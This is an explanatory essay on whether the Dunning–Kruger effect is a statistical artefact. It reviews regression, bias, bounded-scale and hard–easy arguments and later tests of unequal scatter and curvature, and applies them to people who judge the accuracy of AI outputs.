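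Kruger and Dunning's side replied mainly to the first explanation, luck. They estimated how unreliable their tests were, corrected for it, and found that most of the pattern remained. Luck therefore can't fully explain the pattern, but the correction does not account for doubt, and people can be equally doubtful at every level of skill.

### Why the published graphs are lopsided

Regression on its own produces errors of equal size at both ends, but the errors in the famous graphs are unequal. On the first logic test in the 1999 study, the bottom quarter placed themselves 50 percentile points too high and the top quarter only 18 points too low.

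Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, explained the difference by adding the well-known tendency of most people to rate themselves above average. If everyone adds the same number of points to their self-estimate, the low scorers' overestimate grows and the high scorers' underestimate shrinks. If all the overseers in the 20-output example add 5 points to their confidence, the bottom quarter appear 15 points overconfident and the top quarter 5 points underconfident, even though the strong overseers have no more insight into their own performance than the weak ones do.

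The same adjustment works fairly well on the original data. Students on that logic test placed themselves 11 percentile points too high on average. Subtracting 11 points from every estimate leaves the bottom quarter 39 points too high and the top quarter 29 points too low. With about 11 students in each quarter, the remaining difference in the size of the errors could be chance. In their own replication, Krueger and Mueller found that the errors were no longer lopsided once they statistically removed either the regression or the general tendency to rate oneself highly. They also tested several variables that might have linked low skill to poor self-estimates, and found no evidence that any of them did.

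Burson, Larrick and Klayman made the idea more precise in 2006 with their noise-plus-bias model. In this model, people's estimates of their standing are noisy everywhere on the scale, and a general bias moves all of them up or down. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble with Overconfidence*, report that on difficult tasks people tend to mistakenly believe they are worse than others. If the overseers in the example each subtracted 5 points instead of adding them, the bottom quarter's estimates would be 5 points too high and the top quarter's 15 points too low. The best overseers would then appear to judge themselves least accurately. A lack of insight doesn't easily explain this reversal, because it should make weak performers worse at judging themselves on both easy and hard tasks.

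### What random self-ratings can refute

*Debunking the Dunning–Kruger effect* (Gaze, 2023) describes the best-known attack on Kruger and Dunning's 1999 study. Gaze and his colleagues created 1,154 fictional people and gave each one a random test score and a random self-ranking from 1 to 100. They then sorted these people into quarters by score, as Kruger and Dunning had done. Random self-rankings average 50, so the bottom quarter, whose true average percentile is 12.5, "overestimated" themselves by 37.5 percentile points.

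Adding the real students' general bias of 11 points brings this to 48.5, close to the 50 points that Kruger and Dunning found. The match is worse for the top quarter, which random rankings plus the bias would put about 26 points too low. The real students in that quarter were only 18 points too low. They may have known slightly more about their standing than random guessing would reflect, or the difference may be chance.

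The simulation shows that the graph alone can't establish that low scorers have less insight than high scorers (claim C), because a population in which everyone has the same insight produces the same graph. The simulation doesn't show that real people have insight. Its fictional people have none, since their self-rankings are unrelated to their scores, so claim B, that people cannot tell where they go wrong, fits them about as well as it could fit anyone. Their rankings would also badly mislead a manager who took them literally. Gaze concludes that people can judge their own competence, but he bases this on a separate study in which students rated their answers to a science test.

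On the 1999 logic test, the bottom quarter of students overestimated their raw scores by 4.6 questions. If every student had given the group's average estimate, the bottom quarter would have overestimated by 3.7 questions. So about four-fifths of their error is what we would see if no student knew anything about their own performance. Attributing the error to regression therefore doesn't show that people judge their own performance well.

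### Sorting by confidence instead

Gelman's rule for evaluating predictions is to plot the actual result against the prediction, not the other way round. In the 20-output example, some of the overseers who say 64% were lucky and some weren't, but their scores average 64%. Likewise, those who say 70% average 70%, and those who say 76% average 76%. The slope is therefore 1, and the apparent lack of insight disappears.

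That only works because these overseers report their confidence without error. If the reports are noisy too, sorting by confidence also creates an artefact. In the earlier example of identical, privately calibrated reviewers who enter the wrong number half the time, verdicts marked 90% are right only 79% of the time, which looks like overconfidence. If the same verdicts are sorted by their actual chance of being right, the same calculation shows that those with a 90% chance have an average stated confidence of only 79%, which looks like underconfidence. At the bottom of the scale, the two patterns swap. Verdicts marked 60% are right 71% of the time, which looks like underconfidence, and verdicts with a 60% chance of being right have an average stated confidence of 71%, which looks like overconfidence.

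Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence*, used this reversal to explain why two bodies of research had reached opposite conclusions. In experiments on how people revise their opinions, researchers calculated the objectively correct probability, measured how people's stated probabilities varied with it, and generally found that people were too cautious. In calibration experiments, researchers grouped answers by stated probability, counted how many in each group were right, and generally found overconfidence. Erev and colleagues reanalysed three studies and got both results from the same data, depending on which method they used. They then reproduced both results with a model in which people have a true judgement and report it with random error.

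Harvey (1997) objected that researchers who explain overconfidence this way seem to be using the word for a different phenomenon from the one psychologists set out to explain. The objection has some force, because random errors that are as often too high as too low do not change the overall average, as with the noisy reviewers. If a group of overseers is 85% confident on average and 70% accurate over many outputs, that kind of noise cannot explain the 15-point gap. It can only explain why the gap varies with confidence or with score.

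The right way to sort depends on the purpose. For claim A, it makes sense to sort by confidence, because a team lead has to decide how to act on a reviewer's stated confidence. Noise in the reports is then part of the problem, because it lets extra defects through just as bias does. But the same curve is misleading as evidence about what reviewers privately know.

### The hard–easy effect

The same arithmetic applies to tests as well as people. People are more overconfident on hard sets of questions than on easy ones, and they are often underconfident on very easy sets. With two possible answers per question, overconfidence tends to change to underconfidence where people get about 75% right. Psychologists had long treated this pattern, called the hard–easy effect, as one of the most robust findings about confidence, and some built theories of judgement on it.

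*Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) argues that most of the hard-easy effect is an artefact. In its simplest illustration, true accuracy and average confidence are both 75% on each of four tests, but luck moves the scores to 80%, 70%, 80% and 70%. Subtracting score from confidence gives −5, +5, −5 and +5 percentage points. Score and overconfidence therefore have a correlation of −1, even though confidence is unbiased. This happens because the score is used twice, once on the horizontal axis and once, with a minus sign, in the measure of overconfidence.

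Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, worked out exactly when the effect appears. If d is the proportion correct on a test and f is average confidence, then overconfidence is f − d, and

cov(d, f − d) = cov(d, f) − var(d).

The effect appears whenever this is negative. It must be negative if average confidence varies less from test to test than scores do, which is nearly always the case. Someone who clicks through the confidence scale at random shows the effect because their confidence is unrelated to d, which makes the first term zero. Someone who is perfectly calibrated on every question also shows it, because luck affects their scores but not their confidence.

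Merkle also asked how much random error in confidence would make the effect go away. In the model he used, if people's true confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the error needs a standard deviation of about 41 percentage points. Estimates from real experiments are between 12 and 17 points. He concludes that you can't tell from the effect how good a judge someone is.

This conclusion is about whether the effect appears, not how large it is. For perfectly calibrated judges, the slope of overconfidence on score is reliability minus 1, which is −0.61 in the 20-output example and −0.14 with 200 outputs. A steep slope on a very long test would therefore need another explanation. Juslin and colleagues tried to measure how much of the effect remains after correcting for these problems. In 17 of their own datasets, the slope was −0.63, so overconfidence fell by about 6 points for every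 10-point rise in the share of right answers. To avoid using the same data to measure both difficulty and overconfidence, they split each dataset in two and measured one on each half. This flattened the slope to −0.42. Correcting instead for errors near the ends of the scale flattened it to −0.41, and making both corrections flattened it to −0.20.

The last figure did not differ significantly from zero, but its margin of error was 0.27 either way, so the true effect could still be fairly large. Juslin and colleagues also warn that mistakes in the two corrections could add up. The safest reading is that artefacts explain most of the slope, but we can't tell from these data whether they explain all of it.

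#### Trick questions

The choice of questions, like noise, can make well-informed people look overconfident. *Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) proposes that people answer questions such as "Which of these two German cities is larger?" by using clues that usually work, such as whether a city has a football team in the top division. Among large West German cities in 1988–89, when only one of two cities had such a team, that city was larger 91% of the time. Someone who follows this clue with 91% confidence is perfectly calibrated across all such pairs. If a quiz writer picks exceptions for half of the questions, the same person will get 50% right and appear 41 points overconfident.

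Juslin and colleagues tested this idea on the published literature. They compared 95 question sets that researchers had put together in the usual way with 35 sets drawn at random from a defined population, such as all the countries in the world. Average confidence was 73% for both, but accuracy was 64% on the usual sets and 72% on the random ones, so people were overconfident by 9 points and 1 point respectively. Difficulty explains part of this difference but apparently not all of it. Among hard sets matched for accuracy at 65%, people were still 10 points overconfident on the usual sets and 5 points on the random ones.

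Studies of overseers can have the same problem when researchers plant errors, as Dissanayake and colleagues did with defects that passed the automated checks. If code that passes the checks usually works in a programmer's normal job, a programmer who trusts the checks may be well calibrated at work but badly overconfident in the laboratory. Such a study still shows that people miss these defects and feel confident when they do. How much their confidence would mislead a team depends on how common such defects are in the code the team receives.

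### The ends of the scale

Random errors in reported confidence cancel out only if they can go in both directions, which they can't at the ends of a scale. On a scale from 50% to 100%, an error can only lower the confidence reported for a verdict that deserves 100%, and can only raise it for a pure guess, which deserves 50%. Average confidence is therefore too low on very easy questions and too high on very hard ones, which again looks like the hard–easy effect.

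Juslin and colleagues estimated the size of these errors from almost 40,000 answers to general-knowledge questions. Their calibration curve closely fitted a model in which people's private judgements are perfectly calibrated but their reports contain random error with a standard deviation of about 14 points. On its own, that error would make people look about 6 points overconfident when they got half the questions right, and about 6 points underconfident when they got all of them right.

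Magnus and Peresetsky make a much bolder claim, that bounded scales explain the Dunning–Kruger effect without any psychology. Their data come from 665 economics students in Moscow who predicted their grades, out of 100, on a statistics exam. Students made their predictions after finishing the first of two equal parts but before seeing the second. Anyone whose prediction was within 3 points of their grade earned an extra point, and 97% of students took part. Grades averaged 39.8 and predictions 38.6, so the students were not overconfident as a group. Magnus and Peresetsky then shifted each year's predictions so that their average matched the average grade.

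In the first model, a student's prediction is their actual grade plus random noise, with predictions below 0 counted as 0 and those above 100 counted as 100. Statisticians call this a censored model. The noise cancels out near the middle of the scale. But very weak students have more room to guess too high than too low, and the reverse is true for very strong students, so the curve of average predictions flattens at both ends.

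Real students don't predict 0 or 100, however badly or well they expect to do. The second model therefore makes the bounds random. When noise would push a prediction below 0, the student instead predicts a random distance above 0, and when it would push one above 100, the student predicts a random distance below 100. This model produces the familiar curve, in which weak students predict too high and strong students too low. Magnus and Peresetsky report a near-perfect fit and conclude that the effect is a statistical artefact.

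How well the model fits depends on how its noise is estimated. Maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the whole set of individual predictions most probable, gives a standard deviation of 12.7 points. The resulting curve is close to the data for weak students but not for strong ones. The near-perfect fit comes from a second method, which finds the values that bring the model's curve closest to a smoothed curve of the students' average predictions, regardless of how individual predictions scatter. That method gives a standard deviation of 29.6 points.

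A noise level near 30 is too high for these students, whose predictions differed from their grades with a standard deviation of 13.0. Under the curve-fitted version, a student with a grade of 40 would typically miss by about 26 points, even after the bounds had cut off the most extreme guesses. It also sets the random distance from the lower bound to zero, so about 9% of students with a grade of 40 would predict exactly 0. Magnus and Peresetsky introduced random bounds because no student predicts exactly 0.

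With the realistic noise of 12.7, the bounds have almost no effect over most of the scale. For students with a grade of 70, the model then gives an average prediction of about 69.7, because 100 is more than two standard deviations away. The curve-fitted version, which follows the data closely, gives about 64. So the upper bound explains only a few tenths of a point of a shortfall of roughly 6 points. (Only 14% of the grades were above 60, which is about 93 students, so the shape of that part of the curve is uncertain anyway.)

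None of this restores the case for an insight deficit. The students predicted their grades after seeing only half of the exam, so luck in the second half would move their grades away from even sensible predictions. A student unsure of how the first half had gone would also have good reason to guess near the average. Ordinary regression to the mean can therefore explain the shortfall among strong students better than the bounds can. Bounds matter when the distance between people's answers and the end of the scale is small relative to their errors, and for most of these students it was not.

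### When the AI is right 95% of the time

Overseers of a good AI system, on the other hand, always give confidence ratings near the top of the scale. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, and a group of identical overseers accept every output with 95% confidence. They are perfectly calibrated but have no insight into which outputs are wrong.

Each overseer sees 20 outputs, which contain one error on average. By luck, 36% of overseers see no errors and score 100%, so their 95% confidence looks 5 points too low. Another 38% see exactly one error and look perfectly calibrated. The remaining 26% see two or more, score 88% on average and look 7 points overconfident. A graph of these results would show the Dunning–Kruger pattern. It would be slightly lopsided even if overseers had no general tendency to overestimate, because a score can fall far below 95% but can't rise far above it.

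Real overseers differ in skill, but their accuracies have less room to differ near the ceiling. If their true accuracies averaged 95% with a standard deviation of 2 points, a 20-output test would have a reliability of about 0.15, and even a 200-output test would reach only about 0.63. As AI systems improve, a test of fixed length therefore becomes worse at telling strong overseers from weak ones, and luck has more influence on the order in any graph that sorts overseers by score.

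The ceiling also distorts the confidence reports. Juslin and colleagues estimated a 14-point error in such reports for general-knowledge questions, though the figure for AI outputs may differ. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time and an overseer feels 95% sure of each output, but reports it with that error, and any report above 100% is recorded as 100%. Their average report will be about 91.5%, so they will look 3.5 points underconfident. If the AI were right 75% of the time and the overseer felt 75% sure, the same error would lower the average by only about 0.2 points. A researcher who compared an old AI system with a better new one could therefore conclude that people had become too cautious about the new one, when their answers had only moved closer to the top of the scale.

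The distortion can also hide real overconfidence. If the AI is 95% accurate, an overseer who feels 98% sure of each output is 3 points overconfident, but will report about 93% on average and look slightly underconfident. An overseer who feels completely certain of every output will report about 94%, within a point of the AI's actual accuracy. If we compared only average reported confidence with accuracy, this overseer would look better calibrated than one whose private confidence was exactly right.

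## Does any lack of insight remain after the corrections?

Noise, bounded scales and sensible guessing can all make low scorers overestimate themselves most even when everyone has the same insight, but this doesn't prove that everyone does. Psychologists have spent more than twenty years correcting for these artefacts and still disagree about what remains, partly because they mean different things by "the Dunning–Kruger effect".

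### The positions

Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, defends the original explanation that poor performers lack the expertise they would need to recognise their lack of expertise. He argues that the pattern survives the corrections and matters whatever causes it. Among more than 1,100 medical students, those who got a D+ or lower on an exam had expected a B− on average, while those who got an A had expected a B+.

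In *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect* (2022), the psychologists Robert McIntosh and Sergio Della Sala accept the pattern but deny that it is evidence for an insight deficit. They compare skill and self-estimates to height and weight. Very short people are, on average, less extreme in weight than in height, however precisely we measure both, because the two are imperfectly correlated. Similarly, we can't tell from an imperfect correlation between skill and self-estimates why the estimates are imperfect, or whether the weakest performers have any special problem. McIntosh and Della Sala expect that studies with better methods will often show that poor performers are the least able to tell their successes from their failures, but they say this wouldn't make those people overconfident or deluded.

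*The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact* (Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski, 2020) goes further and recommends replacing the usual graph with two other tests.

The grades of Dunning's medical students support claim A, that people's confidence misleads whoever relies on it. But the disagreement is mostly about claim C, that weaker performers have less insight, and the grades can't show whether this is true.

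### Taking luck out of the scores

In Kruger and Dunning's 2002 reply to their critics, most of the pattern remained after they corrected for unreliable tests. According to Dunning, most of it also remained after correction in *Why the unskilled are unaware* (Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, 2008), which added studies in more realistic settings. The usual correction divides the slope of self-estimates on scores by the test's reliability. For the imaginary overseers who judge 20 outputs each and know their own accuracy exactly, the slope and the reliability are both 0.39, so the corrected slope is 1 and they no longer falsely appear to have poor insight. If overseers had no idea of their own accuracy, the slope would be zero before and after the correction.

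Feld, Sauermann and de Grip (2017) asked economics students to estimate their performance on a course exam, but sorted the students by skill using their grades in earlier courses. This avoided using the same exam score both to sort the students and to measure the error in their estimates.

The same design would work for overseers. Suppose a researcher sorts the imaginary overseers by their scores on one batch of 20 outputs and compares their confidence with their scores on a second batch. If the bottom quarter know their own accuracy, they will now look perfectly calibrated. If nobody knows their own accuracy and everyone says 70%, the bottom quarter will look 6 points overconfident, because they will get about 64% of the second batch right.

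Reports of what Feld and colleagues found differ in emphasis. Dunning writes that the effect became somewhat smaller but "survived quite well". Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, describe the same study as an attempt to show that measurement error could account for most of the effect, and say the remaining relation was much weaker than expected. Some of the effect remained on both accounts, but a lack of insight need not explain it. In the overseer example, the 6 points appear even though strong and weak overseers know equally little about their own accuracy.

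### More mistakes to miss

Replication Index points out that low scorers can also overestimate themselves more because they have more mistakes to overlook. Suppose everyone who takes a 20-question test notices 60% of their own mistakes and never doubts a right answer. Someone with 5 right answers makes 15 mistakes, misses 6 of them and estimates a score of 11. Someone with 15 right answers makes 5 mistakes, misses 2 and estimates 17. The weaker person overestimates by three times as much, though both are equally good at spotting their own mistakes.

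This is a real failure of self-knowledge, and no statistical correction should remove it. It would mislead a team lead as badly as an insight deficit would, but it doesn't support claim C.

Dunning offers a study of resuscitation training as evidence that avoids the regression problem. Of 95 medical students, 36 failed the test, and only 3 of those 36 realised it. After they watched a video of their own performance, 17 did. It is hard to blame noise for so many students failing to notice. The video helped without teaching them any new skill, so part of their problem was that they hadn't seen what they were doing. The 19 who watched themselves fail and still didn't recognise it fit Kruger and Dunning's explanation better. But to show that they had less insight than the students who passed, we would also need to know how often the students who passed wrongly thought they had failed.

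In Dunning's other example, people are asked what £100 becomes after 20 years at 5% interest, compounded every year. The right answer is £265, but people who think interest grows in a straight line confidently say £200. People with no theory are more aware that they don't know. Dunning, Kruger and a colleague found that the pattern was strongest when people had a systematic misconception of this sort, and McIntosh and Della Sala accept that such cases have a psychological cause. The example shows why some errors come with high confidence. It also counts against a simple link between skill and insight, because people who know nothing about compound interest judge their own knowledge more accurately than those who have half-learned it.

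### A model of how people estimate their scores

Jansen and colleagues tried to separate equal insight from unequal insight by modelling how a sensible person would estimate their own score. They began with the Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing. A person with ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ)).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Each question in their studies had five options, so the researchers allowed for lucky guesses by raising the chance to

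G = 0.2 + 0.8P.

The next step adds insight. After each question, the person forms an impression of whether their answer was right, and this impression is mistaken with probability ε. The chance that they believe they were right is therefore

(1 − ε)G + ε(1 − G).

If ε is 0, the person always knows whether an answer was right. If it is 0.5, their impressions are worthless.

The person also starts with a belief about their own ability, which the model represents as a bell curve. Bayes' rule combines this prior belief with the evidence from the test, and the researchers convert the result into an estimated score. A more optimistic prior raises everyone's estimate. A higher ε makes people rely less on the evidence, so their estimates vary less with their actual scores. With an optimistic prior and the same ε for everyone, the model produces the familiar lopsided graph.

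Jansen and colleagues compared that equal-insight version with one in which ε depends on the person's score:

ε = ε₀ − α × (share of questions answered correctly).

If α is positive, low scorers misjudge their answers more often. The two versions make similar predictions for average scorers and differ mainly at the extremes, so the researchers needed a very large sample. They recruited Americans online, gave them 20 questions based on Kruger and Dunning's original materials, and asked them afterwards how many they had got right. After exclusions, 3,515 people took the grammar test and 3,543 took the logic test. Participants overestimated their scores by an average of 2.3 questions in grammar and 1.4 in logic.

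The unequal-insight version fitted better on both tests, and the improvement was far too large to be due to chance. In the best fit for grammar, ε fell from 0.45 for someone with no right answers to 0.35 for someone with a perfect score. For logic, it fell from 0.50 to 0.35. Someone with 5 right answers out of 20 would therefore misjudge about 43% of their grammar answers, compared with 38% for someone with 15 right. In logic, the figures would be 46% and 39%.

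#### How each side reads the result

Dunning takes this as support for the 1999 explanation. McIntosh and Della Sala reply that the model with the extra assumption fitted only slightly better, that the assumption accounts for a small part of the pattern at the extremes, and that the two versions look the same when the data are grouped into quarters. Jansen and colleagues had themselves pointed out that this grouping hides the difference.

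Based on the published error totals, the equal-insight version typically missed a person's estimate by 3.76 questions in grammar and 3.97 in logic. Letting insight vary with score reduced these misses to 3.74 and 3.94. The reduction looks small partly because most of the error comes from people with the same score giving different estimates, which neither version accounts for. Compared with predicting the average estimate for everyone, the equal-insight version removes about 7.7% of the squared error in grammar and 4.0% in logic. Letting insight vary removes another 1.0% and 1.5%. These gains are small in absolute terms, but the gain in logic is more than a third of what the equal-insight version explains there.

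A more serious problem is that nobody in these studies rated individual answers, so ε is not a measured error rate. Jansen and colleagues fixed how firmly people hold their prior beliefs and let ε vary, but they show that fixing ε and varying the firmness of the priors works about as well. An ε of 0.35 gives nearly the same predictions as perfect knowledge of every answer combined with a prior that is twice as narrow. Low scorers may therefore be worse at spotting their mistakes, or more reluctant to lower their opinion of themselves when they spot them. The researchers use the phrase "insensitivity to evidence" in their conclusion to cover both possibilities.

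Even if the whole gap of 5 to 8 percentage points between fairly weak and fairly strong performers reflects a difference in insight, it is little reason to trust strong reviewers' confidence and ignore that of weak ones. The gap would also be very hard to detect in a typical study of overseers. Before collecting data, Jansen and colleagues estimated that 4,000 people per test would give them only a little over an 80% chance of a result favouring unequal insight.

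### Looking for scatter and curvature

Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Study Report*, show that a simulation can closely match the trend in people's self-estimates without assuming an insight deficit. They gave intelligence tasks to 1,817 Americans and asked them how many of 100 people of their own age and gender they would beat. The bottom quarter placed themselves at the 63rd percentile on average and the top quarter at the 70th. The researchers then simulated people whose estimates lay between their true ability and the average, and added 6 IQ points to every estimate. The simulated trend line lay almost on top of the real one. This is weak evidence that real people estimate their ability this way, because the two adjustments set the line's slope and height and can reproduce nearly any straight line. To find an insight deficit, researchers need to look for a pattern that changing a line's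 slope and height cannot produce.

Gignac and Zajenkowski proposed two such signs. One is greater scatter in low scorers' self-estimates, which should be more erratic if low scorers know less about their ability. The Glejser test checks for this. The researcher fits a straight line that predicts self-estimates from scores, then correlates the scores with the absolute distance of each person's estimate from the line. A negative correlation is evidence that low scorers have less insight.

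The other sign is curvature. If self-estimates track ability less well among low scorers, the line should be nearly flat at the bottom and steeper at the top. The researcher adds a squared term to the equation,

self-estimate = a + b × score + c × score²,

and checks whether c is positive and whether the curve fits noticeably better than the straight line. Regression to the mean and a general tendency to rate oneself highly normally leave the line straight, so they should not set off this test.

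Gignac and Zajenkowski applied both tests to 929 people who had rated their own intelligence and taken an intelligence test. The usual graph by quartile showed the Dunning–Kruger pattern, but the Glejser correlation was only −0.05 and the relation between self-rated and measured intelligence was essentially linear.

#### Hiller's objection

People in that study rated their intelligence by marking one of 25 columns, which the researchers converted to IQ scores from 40 to 160 in steps of five. Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, argues that this conversion misrepresents what people meant. Someone who marks column 20 probably thinks they are smarter than about 80% of people, which is an IQ of about 112, but the conversion gives them 135, which only 1% of people exceed. Someone who marks column 10 probably means about 95 but gets 85. Hiller concludes that the conversion hid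 overestimation among low scorers and exaggerated it among high scorers.

Hiller's objection matters for the Glejser and curvature tests only if equal steps between columns don't represent equal steps in what people believe, which is possible. Both tests use distances from a fitted line, and converting columns to IQ in equal steps only stretches that line, so the results would be identical if the researchers had analysed the column numbers themselves. The objection would be strong against a study that subtracted measured IQ from self-rated IQ. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2023), in *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect*, reran their analysis with the conversion that Hiller recommended and again found no evidence for the effect.

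#### Later studies

Dunkel, Nedelec and van der Linden (2023) repeated the tests on a nationally representative American survey and found modest support for the effect. Their measure of self-rated intelligence combined only two questions, one with six possible answers and one with four. Hiller criticises how they converted the answers into IQ scores, since nobody has shown that self-rated intelligence follows the same bell curve as IQ.

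Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025), in *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, used better measures of ability. They followed 4,429 people born in Britain in one week of 1970 and combined 18 tests taken at ages 5, 10 and 16. For self-ratings, they combined seven questions from ages 10 and 16, such as whether the child was good at mathematics or thought "I am clever". The relation between ability and self-rating was clearly curved. According to their equation, one extra standard deviation of ability goes with a rise in self-rating of about 0.3 standard deviations among people one standard deviation below average ability, and about 0.8 among people one standard deviation above it.

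The curve explained 27.6% of the variation in self-ratings, compared with 25.0% for a straight line. Adamecz and colleagues describe this as a 10% improvement in fit, which is a relative gain. The result also depends on the scale. When they replaced the scores with percentile ranks, the relative gain fell to about 2%. Hiller worried about this kind of sensitivity because how clever a teenager thinks they are has no natural unit. A few questions with two or three possible answers may also not distinguish someone who feels slightly below average from someone who feels far below it, and that alone could flatten the bottom of the curve.

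Creativity is harder to judge in oneself because no answer is simply right. In *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity*, Lebuda, Hofer and colleagues (2024) asked 425 people, and then another 317, to think of creative uses for everyday objects such as a brick. Independent raters scored the ideas. Participants rated their own creativity before and after the task, both in general and compared with other people, which gave eight comparisons across the two samples. The graph of quarters showed the Dunning–Kruger pattern in all eight. The Glejser test supported it in four, with correlations between −0.10 and −0.13. The curvature test supported it in only one, and that result failed to replicate.

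| Study | People | Unequal scatter | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), intelligence | 929 | No (−0.05) | No |
| Jansen and colleagues, grammar and logic | 3,515 and 3,543 | Not tested | Yes, about 1 and 1.5 points of extra variation explained |
| Lebuda and colleagues, creativity | 425 and 317 | In 4 of 8 comparisons | In 1 of 8 comparisons |
| Adamecz and colleagues, childhood ability | 4,429 | Yes, but they distrust the test | Yes, 2.6 points of extra variation explained |

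The clearest positive results come from the largest samples, as one would expect if a small effect exists and small studies usually miss it. *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?* (Hofer, Mraulak and colleagues, 2022), which tested only 281 people, found some support for the effect in verbal intelligence and none in numerical, spatial or general intelligence.

People can be poor judges of their own performance even when these tests give a negative result. In the creativity study, self-ratings correlated only weakly with actual performance (0.14 to 0.31). The people with the least creative ideas were no worse than others at judging themselves, mainly because everyone was bad at it.

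### Can noise fool these tests too?

As Gignac himself pointed out in 2022, the Glejser test ignores the direction of errors, so it can't distinguish overestimation from underestimation. It can also miss the pattern Kruger and Dunning described. If every low scorer confidently expects 60%, their estimates don't scatter at all, and that consistency will count in their favor on the test.

Bounded scales can bias results in the opposite direction, by producing a pattern that looks like an insight deficit. In *Unskilled and unaware*, Coutinho, Thomas and colleagues (2024) asked 653 students in the United Arab Emirates to estimate their quiz scores out of 100. Students in the bottom quarter gave estimates averaging 71 (SD 11.4), while those in the top quarter gave estimates averaging 86 (SD 8.3). The strong students' estimates varied less, as an insight deficit would predict, but they also had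 less room to vary before reaching 100.

Luck also adds noise to the scores, and Song and Yuan (2026) warn in *Testing Heteroskedasticity Under Measurement Error* that standard tests for unequal scatter can easily give misleading results when the predictor is noisy. In the 2025 simulations they cite, which included Glejser's test, noise pushed the false-alarm rate far from its intended level and made real differences much harder to detect.

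The imaginary overseers show how the Glejser test can wrongly suggest a lack of insight. Luck affects scores less for people who are nearly always right, so a high score indicates a person's true accuracy more precisely than a middling one. As a result, stated confidence scatters by about 6.7 points among overseers who score 50%, but by about 5.7 points among those who score 90%. This would produce a Glejser correlation of about −0.06, as large as the one Gignac and Zajenkowski found, even though the imaginary overseers have perfect self-knowledge.

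The curvature test is less distorted by ordinary luck, but multiple-choice guessing can make its result misleading. Suppose a test has 20 five-option questions, and equal numbers of people know 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 20 of the answers. Everyone knows exactly which answers they know, guesses the rest, and expects to get a fifth of the guesses right. Someone who knows none of the answers therefore estimates a score of 4.

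| Actual score | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 5.1 |
| 16 | 15.8 |
| 18 | 17.8 |

Between scores of 2 and 4, the average estimate rises by only 0.7, because most of the difference between these people comes from lucky guessing. Between 16 and 18, it rises by the full 2 points. The line is therefore flatter at the bottom than at the top, which would count as evidence of a deficit under the curvature test. Jansen and colleagues partly guarded against this by including guessing in both versions of their model, but a simple squared term doesn't account for guessing.

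Gignac (2024), in *Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger effect*, found the same weakness in real data. He analysed grammar and logic results from two samples of about 3,500 people each. The tests and sample sizes match those of Jansen and colleagues. He compared a straight line with a flexible curve and measured how far the curve rose above the line at the lowest scores. The extra overestimation reached 7 to 9 percentile points, but only for about 0.2% of participants (roughly seven people per sample), all of whom scored no better than chance. Reliability at the extremes was only about 0.40, so even their results are hard to interpret.

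Gignac's conclusion that researchers are unlikely to find a meaningful effect in more than a tiny part of the population goes further than his data. He measured departure from a straight line, but a straight line is compatible with very poor self-knowledge as long as it is spread evenly. In Jansen and colleagues' estimates, insight also changes gradually across the whole range of scores, so ordinary weak and strong performers may still differ slightly. These data do rule out the popular picture in which a quarter of the population is unaware of its own incompetence and the rest judge themselves accurately.

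### Do low scorers know that their estimates are unsure?

People who give a wrong estimate may still suspect that it is wrong, and they may admit ignorance when asked in a different way. PsyPost's *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge* describes research by Hall and Smith, who asked students how much they knew about politics in general. The students consistently recognised that they didn't know much. Hall and Smith suggest that asking people about a test they have just taken prompts them to assume they did better than average.

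Other researchers ask people how confident they are in their own estimates, which is called a second-order judgment. A student might estimate an exam score of 70 out of 100 and then say they are not at all sure of it. Coutinho and colleagues review several such studies. Miller and Geraci (2011) found that low-performing students overestimated their exam scores but were less confident in those estimates than high performers were. Händel and Fritzsche (2016) found much the same and described such students as "unskilled but subjectively aware".

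People who are less confident don't necessarily know when they are wrong. A later reanalysis of Händel and Fritzsche's data found that low performers were about equally confident whether their estimates were close or far off. They seem to have known that they were generally poor judges of their scores, but not whether their own estimates were among the worst.

Coutinho and colleagues looked for that finer awareness in their 653 students, who rated their confidence in their estimates from 1 to 5. The weaker students were again less sure, with average confidence rising from 3.2 in the bottom quarter to 3.9 in the top quarter. But within the bottom quarter, the students whose estimates were furthest off were the most confident in them. Their confidence was about half a point higher for every extra 25 points of error. In the top quarter, students with larger errors were less confident. The researchers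 conclude that low performers don't realise that their estimates are biased.

The reversal has a simpler explanation. In every quarter, students who gave higher estimates were also more confident in them. The relation between confidence and error changes direction only because nearly everyone in the bottom quarter guessed too high, while the larger errors in the top quarter tended to be guesses that were too low. For example, if two students both scored 47, one who confidently estimates 85 is further off than one who estimates 60 and is unsure. If both scored 89, one who confidently estimates 88 is closer than one who estimates 75 and is unsure.

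The students' optimism about their scores and their confidence in those estimates may therefore be largely the same feeling measured twice. If so, asking weak performers how sure they are of their estimates adds little protection against overestimation. They will sound less sure on average than strong performers, but the weak performers who have overestimated themselves most will still tend to sound the surest.

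## Do people who work with AI misjudge their own results?

Most of the studies in the Dunning–Kruger debate tested people working alone. When an AI helps, people can misjudge the result because they are wrong about themselves, about the AI, or about both.

In the best-known experiment, Fernandes and colleagues gave 246 people 20 logical reasoning problems from the American Law School Admission Test and required them to send ChatGPT at least one prompt per problem. Participants averaged 12.98 right answers, but afterwards their average estimate was 16.50. The model, GPT-4o, averaged 13.65 when the researchers ran it alone 100 times. People who took the same test without AI in a study by Jansen and colleagues averaged 9.45. The summary of the Fernandes preprint gives the gain as three points and the overestimate as four, but both are about 3.5.

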